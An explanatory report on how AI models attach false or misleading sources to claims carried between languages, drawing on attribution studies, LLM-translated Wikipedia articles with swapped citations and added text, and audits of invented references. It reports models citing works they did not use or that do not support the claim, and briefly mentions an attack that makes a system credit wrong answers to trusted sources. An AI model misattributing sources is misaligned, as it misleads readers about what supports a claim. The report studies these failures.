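# Provenance laundering: how claims gain false sources when AI models carry them between languages

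## How a claim can lose its source between languages

Provenance laundering is the replacement of a claim's real source with a false or misleading one as the claim moves between languages. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search, move claims mainly by translating texts, including their footnotes, and by answering questions in one language from documents in another. In both cases, the model can cite a work that does not exist, one that does not support the claim, or one that supports the claim but that the model did not use.

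"Laundering" here means that a claim of unclear origin ends up looking well sourced to the reader. It doesn't imply that the model intends this. The related term "citation laundering" has several meanings. In *CiteShade* (2026), it is a deliberate attack in which someone who controls one web page gets a system to give a wrong answer and credit it to a trusted source. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) uses it only for citing a real, relevant source for too strong a claim, such as "will ensure" where the evidence only warrants "may help". In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) apply it to pages that all repeat one weak original and so pass for independent confirmation. Much of the useful research uses neither term and appears under topics such as hallucinated references or cross-lingual question answering. Nobody seems to have traced claims from an original source in one language to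 the citation a reader sees in another, so the evidence is fragmentary.

### Three tests of a citation

Provenance is where a claim came from, including any translations and copies it passed through. Attribution is the link between a statement and the document an answer cites for it. A document supports a statement if a reader would accept that the document says so.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned that last idea into a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence *s* meets the standard for a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would agree to "According to *P*, *s*". In their example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release of his first solo album in November 1968. The sentence "Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes because a reader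 would accept it from those dates, even though the passage never states his age. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be judged until someone specifies who and when. AIS deliberately doesn't assess whether *P* is true or trustworthy, so a false passage can fully support a false claim.

The test is harder when the reader and the document do not share a language. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) translated passages into the reader's language in one version of the test and everything into English in the other. The verdicts differed on 4% to 10.5% of examples, depending on the language. When the question was how many *countries* the United States contains, English-speaking raters, but not Telugu-speaking ones, accepted a passage describing the USA as "composed of 50 states" as support for the answer "50".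 The researchers suspect that the English speakers read the question loosely because they were familiar with the USA. Instead of human raters, many studies use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another.

AIS does not measure whether the system actually used the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that this matters too. If a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so, it may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have learned the answer in training and then matched a page to it, which they call post-rationalisation. The output is the same in both cases. They count a citation as "faithful" only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

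Putting these together gives three tests:

- **Existence:** does the cited work exist?
- **Support:** does it say what the answer claims?
- **Origin:** is it where the claim came from?

The origin test has a near and a far version. The near version, which Wallat and colleagues define, concerns the document the system took the claim from. The far version concerns where that document got the claim. For translated material, readers often need the far version.

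A citation can link to a working page on the right topic that still doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. Among the leading commercial models of early 2026, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts 39% to 77% of the time. The researchers used another model to judge the citations, after calibrating it by hand.

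The origin test needs an experiment, because neither the answer nor the page reveals what the model relied on. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then ran the question again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the four words were added to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, it cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. The experiment used a small open model working in English. Wallat and colleagues used a much larger model, without Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, and put the share of post-rationalised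 citations as high as 57%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the set-up, but neither study found it negligible.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A small Bengali newspaper, *Swasthya Barta* ("Health News"), tests the fifty wells of a village and reports that thirty-one contain more arsenic than the law allows. Someone later asks an AI assistant in English about the village's water. The assistant answers that thirty-one of the fifty wells exceed the legal limit, which is what the newspaper found.

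A fabricated source is one that does not exist. For example, the assistant might cite an article in the "Journal of Delta Wells", with authors and page numbers, when there is no such article or journal. A swapped source is a real work cited for something it does not say. For example, the assistant might link to a World Health Organization fact sheet on arsenic that does not mention the village.

Suppose a national English-language daily sent its own reporter, who retested the wells and also counted thirty-one. The assistant takes the figure from the Bengali report but cites the daily. A reader who follows the link will find the claim confirmed, but the daily is still a stand-in source, a real work that supports the claim but is not where the assistant got it.

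Finally, an English website machine-translates the Bengali report and publishes the result without credit. The assistant takes the figure from this page and cites the page as its source. The page is a derivative copy, meaning a translation or rewrite that does not show its origin. The citation correctly identifies the page the assistant used, but the reader still thinks the website tested the wells.

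| The assistant cites | Does it exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is it where the claim came from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "Journal of Delta Wells" (fabricated) | No | No | No |
| The fact sheet (swapped) | Yes | No | No |
| The English daily (stand-in) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The uncredited translation (derivative copy) | Yes | Yes | Near origin yes, far origin no |
| *Swasthya Barta* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

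A stand-in seems harmless for a single settled fact, since the reader can check the claim and it holds up, and the citation would satisfy AIS. A derivative copy is harder to excuse. If *Swasthya Barta* finds a laboratory error and corrects thirty-one to thirteen, the uncredited translation keeps the old figure and doesn't direct readers to the new one. Someone who finds the figure in three such translations may also mistake one newspaper's test for three separate tests.

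Library catalogues have a similar problem. *Challenges posed by translations*, a post on the library cooperative OCLC's blog Hanging Together, describes an algorithm that guessed a book's original language from the language in which libraries held the most copies. This worked well until it was applied to Japanese authors whose books libraries mostly hold in Chinese. The cataloguer then had to find the Japanese titles and flag the Chinese ones as translations.

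### Two routes between languages

In direct translation, someone asks a model to put a Bengali article into English. The model has to carry over the claim, the references, and the words that show who vouches for the claim. Those words are easy to lose. Jiao and colleagues note that many languages require speakers to mark in the grammar how they know what they say. English does not, so a translator must add something like "reportedly" or drop the information.

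Translation systems also add words. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, reports that when colloquial Sinhala leaves out the doer of an action and English grammar requires one, the systems supply it. The paper treats these additions as valid, and most of them must be. But if the missing doer is the person who made the claim, the system is guessing who the source is. In footnotes, a model can translate a title it should have left alone, lose a link, or write a reference that was never in the original, as has happened in AI-translated Wikipedia articles.

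The longer route is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a system searches for documents and gives them to a model to answer from. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cross-lingual settings. In one, the user asks in a language such as German and every document is in English, as with a company help desk that has an English-only database. In the other, the documents are in both languages and the answer may need both. In the paper's example, the question is whether the United States or Germany won its first gold medal earlier at the 2024 Olympics. A German article reports a German swimmer's win on 27 July, and an English one reports that the Americans won theirs in the last race of the same day. Because the answer, Germany, depends on both articles, an accurate citation must include both.

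Problems can start with the retriever, the part of the system that searches for candidate documents. CORA, the system that Muller and colleagues studied, ranks Wikipedia passages in all languages together, yet most of its top passages were in English or in the language of the question. If a user asks about the village wells in English, the retriever may never find the Bengali report.

Many systems then use a reranker to order the candidate passages, and only the top few go to the model. CORA passed on an average of five passages for Bengali questions and ten for Japanese ones. If a fluent English copy outranks the Bengali original, the original may not reach the model, which then cannot cite it from the search results.

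Liu and colleagues found that when documents were in two languages, the five models they tested struggled mainly with reasoning across the languages, more than with writing the answer in a language other than English. A subtler failure is to treat copies of a claim as independent evidence. Jiao and colleagues gave twelve models sets of five pages about fictional facts, where every page ultimately depended on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post that admits to guessing. Seven of the models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the scenarios, and the other five did so in 5% or fewer. When the researchers made the wording of all the pages equally neutral, so that only the citations between pages revealed the shared origin, just three models still responded sharply to it. All the pages were in English. An uncredited translation would give a model even less information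 about the claim's origin, since it contains neither an admission of weakness nor a citation to follow.

At the writing step, a model may ignore the documents and answer from its training. Muller and colleagues found that, among CORA's answers that exactly matched the reference answer, 47% in Japanese and 33% in Bengali were not supported by any passage the model was given. CORA is now an old and small system, but the result shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the documents contained it. If a model must cite one of its passages for an unsupported answer, the result is a swapped source.

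Some systems divide the work among several agents, with one model summarising for the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warns that facts and citations can get corrupted at these handovers. Jiao and colleagues measured one such loss. In 100 cases where a claim had a weak origin, GPT-4o recognised this 97 times when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary cut that number to 3.

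Citing comes last. In some systems, the model writes an answer first, and a separate search then looks for documents that fit it. Wallat and colleagues describe such citations as unfaithful by design. This report calls them stand-ins when the document happens to agree with the answer and swapped sources when it does not. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a bibliographic database may find the right record but still corrupt its details while processing the search results. Researchers have separately measured language preference, the tendency of models to use or cite documents in some languages over equally good ones in others.

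### References from memory

A model that has no search results, or ignores them, can still produce a reference that looks right. It learned what references look like from vast amounts of text, and it has memorized the parts of some real references better than those of others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique and received a reference to a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal came from different real publications.

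Niimi then collected 100 references from the same model on twenty computing topics. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. References to more highly cited papers were more accurate, and the model reproduced them almost word for word from about 1,200 citations upwards. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts, venues only for much better-known papers, and years hardly at all. A partly correct reference therefore tends to have the right title and first author, which readers look at first.

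Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale, with 38 models and about 8,900 references on 24 topics. They fitted this curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the model's size, measured in parameters, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much the model saw of it in training. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Across 16 models of known size, size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. The suggested explanation is that a fact the model rarely saw leaves a weak signal, which interference from everything else the model has stored can overwhelm.

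Neither study varied the language of the cited works, so applying their findings to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training or search, is an extrapolation. It seems plausible that references to works in these languages would fare worse for the same reason, and that references to a village story in a small Bengali newspaper would fare among the worst.

Invented references can also include real identifiers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes references in published medical papers that pair a plausible but non-existent title with an unrelated paper's identifier. In one article on surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A checker that tests only whether the identifier resolves would accept all such pairings.

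### Real works that look invented

The existence test can also wrongly reject real works, because translation makes them hard to find. *The Impact of Globalization on the non-English Higher Education* (Nikolarea, 2025) gives examples from Greek. One international publication lists a Greek book chapter only as "Working conditions of three immigrant groups in Athens", with the note "(in Greek)". Another gives a title only in Latin letters, "O plithysmos tis Dodekanisou". Neither entry includes the title in Greek script, which a reader would need to search a Greek catalogue. Style rules can require similar omissions. Cambridge LibGuides' *Referencing Guide 6th edition* tells students to give authors' names in Latin letters and leave out the original script.

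There is also more than one way to write a name in Latin letters. The Association of Research Libraries' 2022 article *UCLA Library/OCLC Non-roman Script Project Bridges Access Gaps to Research Materials* uses Tchaikovsky as its example. American and European libraries follow different standards, so a searcher has to know whether to type "Tch" or "Ch". Bengali has several competing systems. The first word of the newspaper name *Swasthya Barta* becomes "Sbāsthya" when converted letter by letter and something like "Shastho" when converted by sound, and a translator might call the whole paper "Health News". A search for one of these names may not find the others, even though they all refer to the same newspaper.

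Including the original script in catalogue records would help, but many records lack it. ARL reported that in WorldCat 93% of Hindi records, 80% of Urdu records and 73% of Russian records existed only in Latin letters. Coverage is improving, and in October 2025 the Library of Congress began expanding original scripts in its records in phases. A notice on an American Library Association forum lists Bengali in the first phase.

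All this complicates the automatic detection of fabricated sources. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts a reworded title as hallucinated if the authoritative databases contain no exact or canonical match. A correctly translated title can fail this test too, though the rule is reasonable for English papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, was more cautious. Its automatic search found no match for 239 entries, but the researchers treated these only as candidates for manual checking, since an indexing gap or odd formatting could explain a miss. A match doesn't prove that a paper exists, either. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a nonexistent paper that has an entry in Google Scholar.

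## Invented and swapped sources in AI-translated Wikipedia articles

The best-documented case of false sources in AI translation concerns the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with language models. In January 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia compared some of OKA's translations with the originals and checked some of the cited books. They found footnotes citing pages about other people, a footnote citing a different book from the one in the original, and whole sections that were not in the original article. Most of the evidence comes from a long discussion on the site's administrators' noticeboard. The search company Kagi (2026) saved a copy on 21 February, while the discussion was still open.

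AI-translated Wikipedia articles are easier to check than chatbot answers because the original article is public. Anyone who reads both languages can see whether a footnote changed in translation.

### How OKA translates an article

Jonathan Zimmermann, who edits Wikipedia as 7804j, announced OKA in October 2022. In January 2026 he told editors that more than 80 translators had created over 13,000 articles, 4,800 of them in English. His April retrospective, *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), reports that about half of the articles are in Spanish or Portuguese. Most recruits are new to editing Wikipedia.

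Under OKA's instructions, the translator picks an article from a shared list and copies its source code, the marked-up text that includes the footnotes, into a chatbot. The accompanying prompt asks for a translation and for changes to the references. The model should leave the titles of books and papers in the original language but add a translation of each, keep identifiers such as ISBNs as they are, put dates into English style, and replace one footnote template with another. The translator then pastes the result into a draft page, proofreads it and checks every link and reference by hand.

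According to the instructions, the main advantage of language models over tools like DeepL is that they can handle this markup. This also means that the model generates every footnote anew. The prompt protects the identifiers, but the procedure's only safeguard against a changed surname or page number is the translator's final check.

The prompt also includes an instruction not to add text that was not in the original. This instruction may well have been added late, since an editor suggested one like it on 26 January 2026, a week into the noticeboard discussion, and Zimmermann replied that he had put it in.

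Other parts of the instructions encourage translators to do more than translate. If an article is poorly sourced, they can skip it, translate only the sourced parts, or translate everything and find sources for the rest. Two of the headings are "Don't limit yourself to translations" and "Perfect is the enemy of good". The warning about invented content describes it as happening "in rare cases".

OKA started with conventional machine translation and moved to language models as they improved. It long preferred Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 it switched its recommendation to Claude and ChatGPT, after its own study found that they made fewer errors. The instructions describe Gemini and DeepSeek as good, but warn that Gemini tends to summarise or omit text and that DeepSeek often gets markup wrong.

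The pay is low by Swiss standards. A job posting quoted in 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* offers $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week. One editor calculated that this comes to $2.29 an hour. Zimmermann replied that this was the rate for the trial period, that regular translators get up to $452 and mentors up to $634, and that all these rates are above the minimum wage where they live. Several editors called the pay exploitative. Another editor found from World Bank figures that the trial rate was well above average incomes in Nigeria and India.

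The time allowed per article probably affects the accuracy of footnotes more than the wage does. OKA pays by the hour and sets no quota, but the same posting expects 5 to 20 articles a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves two to eight hours to translate, format and check each one. One editor reported spending an hour trying to verify four sources in one article. At that rate, checking an article's forty footnotes would take ten hours.

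### What the editors found

Editors had complained about OKA long before this. In Kagi's copy of the discussion, the complaints from 2022 to 2024 are mostly about clumsy English, missing links and duplicates of existing articles. Those from January 2026 are about text that wasn't in the original articles. One translation had a passage under "River transport", a section that was empty in the French article. In another, an editor found added text, much of it at the ends of paragraphs. Conventional machine translation can garble sentences but doesn't usually add new ones, so the switch to language models is a natural explanation. Perhaps, though, nobody had compared the texts so closely before.

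Ilyas Lebleu, a native French speaker who edits as Chaotic Enby, did much of the checking. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited page 147 of a book to support the claim that the family came from a lordship in Trégomar, in Brittany. Lebleu found that page 147 covers families from Cadelac to Cado. The La Bourdonnayes are on page 114, which doesn't mention that origin. Most automatic checks would miss this swapped source because the book exists and covers the right family, so someone has to read the cited page to find the error.

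On 23 January, Lebleu wrote that every OKA translation anyone had reviewed closely contained a hallucinated source. Less than two hours later, Lebleu posted a spot-check of five articles translated from French, with better results. The articles on a Colombian banknote and an 1824 mining disaster were accurate apart from a few changed words. The article on the French political crisis of 16 May 1877 was a very good translation with one odd change. Where the French cites "Duclert 2021, p. 122-132", the English cites "Houte 2014, p. 27", a book that the article uses elsewhere. Houte is a stand-in source if it supports the claim and a swapped one if it doesn't, but Lebleu could not say which because neither book was easy to get hold of.

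The article on the 1879 French Senate election was much worse. It was labelled a translation, and the translator had added it in a single edit, but only half of it came from the French. The first two sections were new and cited new sources. For the voting system, they cited pages 45–46 of a *Dictionary of Ministers (1789–1989)*. Those pages describe four politicians who had all died long before the election, before the Third Republic even existed. Lebleu could not find the other main source online, but it seemed to be a set of biographies of great men, which was unlikely to cover how a Senate election was organised.

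The label is arguably a false source as well. Readers trust a translated article partly because of the original, and here they would assume that French editors had written and reviewed the whole text, when half of it had no French original.

In the fifth article, on the French mobilisation of 1914, the original already had unsourced paragraphs, which the translation kept and lengthened. One added sentence gave the length of military service as two years, but a later paragraph explained that it varied as the law changed.

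| Article | What Lebleu found | Kind of false source |
|---|---|---|
| La Bourdonnaye family (draft) | Cited page is about other families | Swapped |
| 1879 French Senate election | Half the text is new, and the cited pages are about unrelated politicians | Swapped, with a translation label that is wrong for the new half |
| 16 May 1877 crisis | One book replaced by another without explanation | Stand-in or swapped, depending on what the second book says |
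| 1914 French mobilisation | New sentences with no source | None, as the source is missing |
| 20,000 Colombian peso note | No notable differences | None |
| 1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster | A few changed words | None |

There is less evidence of sources that were fabricated in the strict sense of not existing. One editor reported that Zimmermann had removed a warning tag from a passage with fabricated sources, and that another such source remained elsewhere in the same article. Zimmermann answered that he had misunderstood whether the passage was a translation or an expansion, and called it an isolated error. In April he acknowledged that the discussion had turned up "specific articles with fabricated citations". Neither he nor the editor named the works, and people use words like "fabricated" loosely. The "hallucinations" in 404 Media's headline, for example, include real books cited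 for the wrong thing. Some of the sources called fabricated may therefore be real works that were swapped in.

An unchanged footnote can also become false if the sentence before it changes. In an article about a street in Warsaw, the Polish version credits two architects with designing a house, but the English version credited them with building it. The Polish also compares the use of certain tiles on one house to a nearby villa, while the English compared the whole house to the villa. Any footnote on such an English sentence would cite a source that supports a slightly different claim.

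The editor who spotted these errors knew no Polish and worked from Google Translate. That was enough to catch the real mistakes, but the editor also got a house number wrong and objected to a "glazed" staircase that other editors later defended. Polish speakers had to sort out which objections were valid, and few volunteers can do this for any given pair of languages.

### Should a translator open the books?

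The editors decided against banning OKA. Instead, they adopted a rule, quoted by 404 Media, on content that "fails verification", Wikipedia's term for text that the cited source does not support. An OKA translator who gets four justified warnings about this within six months is blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete the translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it, whereas normally someone who doubts a passage has to show what is wrong with it.

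The main disagreement was over another part of the original proposal, which required OKA translators to check everything they add against the cited source. Piotr Konieczny, an editor who defended OKA throughout, thought this went far beyond what Wikipedia requires of anyone else. He compared translating an article to moving text from one page to another, and said the community has already accepted the text. Another translator compared it to painting a house, which doesn't require the painter to inspect the structure. Zimmermann agreed that translators should check new sources and anything available online, but expected that having to check every offline book would make translation "effectively impossible".

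The editor who had made the proposal, asilvering, answered that after so many problems nobody could assume OKA's offline citations were accurate. Others suggested a compromise: translators could carry over a footnote without checking it, but had to check any source they or the model had added.

Konieczny's argument is reasonable for a translator who copies footnotes faithfully and relies on the French editors, who relied on the book. The English footnote names only the book, but readers can learn from a credit to the French article that the translator worked from it. The argument is weaker when a language model rewrites the footnotes, because the translator then has to check that each one still matches the French original. The compromise covers this if somebody compares the two reference lists. That comparison would have exposed both the 1877 and the 1879 articles without anyone visiting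 a library.

English Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation is closer to asilvering's position, and it applies to everyone, not just OKA. It lets people translate articles into English with a language model on four conditions. They must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. They must remove all hallucinations and other violations of core policy. They must check the original article's sources, make sure the translation reflects them fairly, and cite inline any claim likely to be challenged. They must also give the credit that Wikipedia's terms of use require for translated text. Raw output can go on a user page or a draft page only if it is tagged as needing review by someone skilled in both languages.

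Zimmermann had helped prompt this debate. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier guideline, adopted on 24 November 2025, that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch. In January, Zimmermann asked whether it also covered translations, since his project depended on them, and his question led to a formal consultation. Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation was in force by 15 March.

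Within days, on 20 March, editors accepted a broader policy against using language models to create articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part and that support was overwhelming. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content". The two exceptions, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), are light copyediting of one's own text and translation from another language's Wikipedia.

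The exception for translation makes sense because many good articles exist in only one language. But it depends on people being able to tell translated text from generated text, and generated text may have entered the 1879 article labeled as a translation. The ban would cover that half of the article today, but an editor would still have to read the French to notice it.

OKA also changed its own practice. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, Zimmermann writes that translators must now leave out any sentence unless they have checked by hand that the inline sources clearly support it. They may not expand the text or draw inferences from sources it doesn't list. This looks much like the requirement he had objected to in January, although he does not mention offline books this time.

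The other new safeguard is a second language model that compares the finished translation with the original and flags discrepancies. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA was rolling this out as a required step and that it seemed highly effective so far. By April he described it more cautiously, as prompts that OKA was testing, and stressed that the second model only supplements human review. He gives no figures. In principle it should catch a new section or a changed footnote, since both are visible in the text. It can't catch a wrong page number that was already in the original, because neither the translation nor the French article shows what is on page 147. OKA is also considering having translators review each other's work before publication.

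### How often it happens

In the April article, Zimmermann writes that well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles "were ever flagged" for problems like these, and that in most of those only a small part of the article was affected. He argues that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or waves of suspended editors, neither of which happened.

The figure is plausible as a count of complaints, but it is not an error rate. An article counts as flagged only if it contains an error and someone also notices and reports it. So, leaving false alarms aside:

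share flagged = share with errors × share of those that someone reports

If editors report one faulty article in ten, a 1% flag rate would mean that 10% of articles are faulty. Nobody knows what share of faulty articles editors actually report, but there are reasons to think it is low. In the noticeboard discussion, one reviewer of new articles recalled an OKA draft with serious problems that several reviewers had missed before another caught them. A second reviewer had accepted a few OKA drafts without specifically checking for translation errors, and thought that investigating them was outside a reviewer's job. Zimmermann himself wrote in January that he was "quite sure" people would find more examples if they really looked.

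The 10,000 articles also include ones in Spanish, Portuguese and other languages, which editors on the English noticeboard had little reason to check. If all the flagged articles were in English, their share of OKA's English output would be at least twice the overall figure, but still small.

The absence of mass deletions is also weak evidence. As proposed, the rule that lets editors delete a blocked translator's work applied only to text added after its adoption, so it could not have led to a purge of older articles. Zimmermann did act on some of the older articles himself. In January, he agreed that two translators seemed to be behind quite a few of the problems and told them to publish nothing new until they had reviewed everything they had written.

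Lebleu's spot-check started from articles that nobody had complained about, but it covered only five, one of which cited clearly unrelated pages. Even if the five had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%. They were actually the first few French translations in an alphabetical list, which is why all their titles start with a number. Lebleu concluded that the average OKA translation is good, and that errors tend to appear where the original has unsourced paragraphs or empty sections. The second finding is more useful, although it also rests on a handful of cases.

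OKA ran its own, much larger study in late 2025 with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss branch of the Wikimedia movement. The study tracked translators' corrections to AI drafts of 119 articles in 10 language pairs. *Ten thousand translated articles* gives the main results. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems that the AI had introduced and 26% with weaknesses already in the original. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that "you cannot publish this output unreviewed".

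These results describe the drafts better than they describe the articles that readers see. The study counts only what translators corrected, but the false sources that caused the trouble were ones that a translator had overlooked or added. The summary also doesn't separate citations from other text or give the number of errors per article, so one can't work out from it how many articles would have a false source.

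The translators in the study may also have been unusually careful. They spent 1,068 hours on 119 articles, or about nine hours each, which is slower than the slowest pace in the job posting. Perhaps the articles were long, or recording the corrections took time. But it would be optimistic to assume that all 10,000 articles were checked as much.

Neither OKA's figures nor the noticeboard discussion includes an error rate. To estimate one, bilingual reviewers would have to look up the footnotes in a random sample of published translations.

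### The model or the translator

Zimmermann attributes the most serious case to a human translator, who he writes added content that was not in the original, including a citation to a page that had nothing to do with the subject. He doesn't name the article, but the description fits the one on the 1879 election. He considers this a bad editorial decision that the AI draft made easier to overlook. He concludes that the main risk arises when translators act as editors and fill gaps.

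This explanation has some support, since OKA's instructions did invite translators to expand articles, but it does not explain the page numbers. Anyone who had looked up the voting system on page 45 of the *Dictionary of Ministers* would have seen that the page was about something else. It seems more likely that a chatbot wrote the sections, whether or not the translator had asked for them, and that nobody checked the references. Konieczny, OKA's main defender in the discussion, also concluded that this translator had used a language model without checking for hallucinations. On that account, the false references were due to both the model and the translator, and perhaps also to a workflow that gave inexperienced people a few hours per article.

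Translators can sometimes explain a questionable wording. The Warsaw article described one house as having "rounded windows", which were not in the Polish text. The translator replied that this was her own mistake, and that she had chosen "glazed" after looking it up in Wiktionary. Without her reply, both wordings would have looked like typical language model errors.

A third possibility is that the error was already in the original article. More than a quarter of the corrections in OKA's study fixed problems that existed before the AI translated the text. Commenting on the La Bourdonnaye draft, Lebleu did not mention whether the French article also cites page 147. If it does, the translation reproduced an existing mistake.

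Telling these apart requires the original, the model's output and the published version. OKA had all three for the 119 articles in its study. For the disputed articles, editors generally had only the original and the published version because, as one long-standing critic complained, OKA's translations tend to appear on Wikipedia in a single edit. The new guideline may help slightly. If translators save the raw output to a user page before correcting it, the page history will show whether the model or a person changed the footnote.

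## Audits of the sources that AI assistants give

Several teams have collected thousands or even millions of references, other than OKA's footnotes, and measured how many cite works that do not exist. Invented references are common when a model writes from memory and less common when it can search the web. They make up a small but growing share of references in published papers. The audits provide much less evidence about differences between languages.

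### References from models without search

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, could not search the web. A program looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases of scholarly works (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and gave each one a score out of 100 for its best match:

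score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each component runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80. By that standard, the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those headline rates are probably much too high. Naser calls scores from 65 to 79 "probable" matches, and when another model checked 75 of these on the web, it judged 71 to be real. Counting all the probable matches as real lowers the range to 9.3% to 23.8%, and the overall rate from 42% to 17%. Of 75 references checked with lower scores, 8 were also real.

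Some prompts gave the model a list of papers and asked it to pick the best ones. The totals seem to include these answers, which would also lower the failure rates. That would explain why only 42% of references failed overall at the strict threshold, even though 74% failed when Naser asked for recent work and 55% when he asked for classic work.

In Naser's test, models gave no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any, but the instructions for those answers said not to cite anything. The result shows that the models followed those instructions. It doesn't establish what Naser also concludes from it, that models invent references only when asked for them.

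*GhostCite* (2026) reports an even wider range across 13 models, from 14.2% invalid references for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Turning on web search, asking for step-by-step reasoning and changing the number of references per request had no consistent effect. The best and worst models both come from Chinese companies, so a developer's home country is a poor predictor of how well its model cites.

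### Invented references in published papers

Authors can catch invented references before they publish, and most references in papers presumably don't come from a model. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many invented references still end up in papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

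The researchers first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and help repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked those up in Google Scholar.

Some real references always go unmatched, so Zhao and colleagues measured how far the unmatched rate had risen above its fairly stable level before ChatGPT, rather than trying to decide which individual references were invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

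Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones. In the bioRxiv preprints that the researchers followed to journal publication, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

*HalluCitation Matters* shows the risk of accusing an author on the basis of an automatic check. The researchers searched 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences and found 2,950 with at least one suspicious reference, but when they checked by hand, they confirmed an invented reference in only 295. They blame the false alarms mostly on errors in extracting text from PDFs and on crude title matching. Confirmed cases still rose from 20 papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

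### Links from systems that search the web

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that AI systems can invent links even when they search the web and could cite the pages they find. An earlier study of medical questions had concluded that such systems avoid invented links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch examined eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. The answers came from DRBench, an existing collection of responses to 100 research questions in Chinese and English.

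The researchers requested the page behind every link in the answers. If the request failed, they looked for the link in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They called a link stale if there was a saved copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and hallucinated if there was no copy from any date. They did not count pages that refused access, because many sites block automated visitors.

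| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Four GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models | 1,421 | 5.4–8.8% | 5.4–8.8% |
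| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

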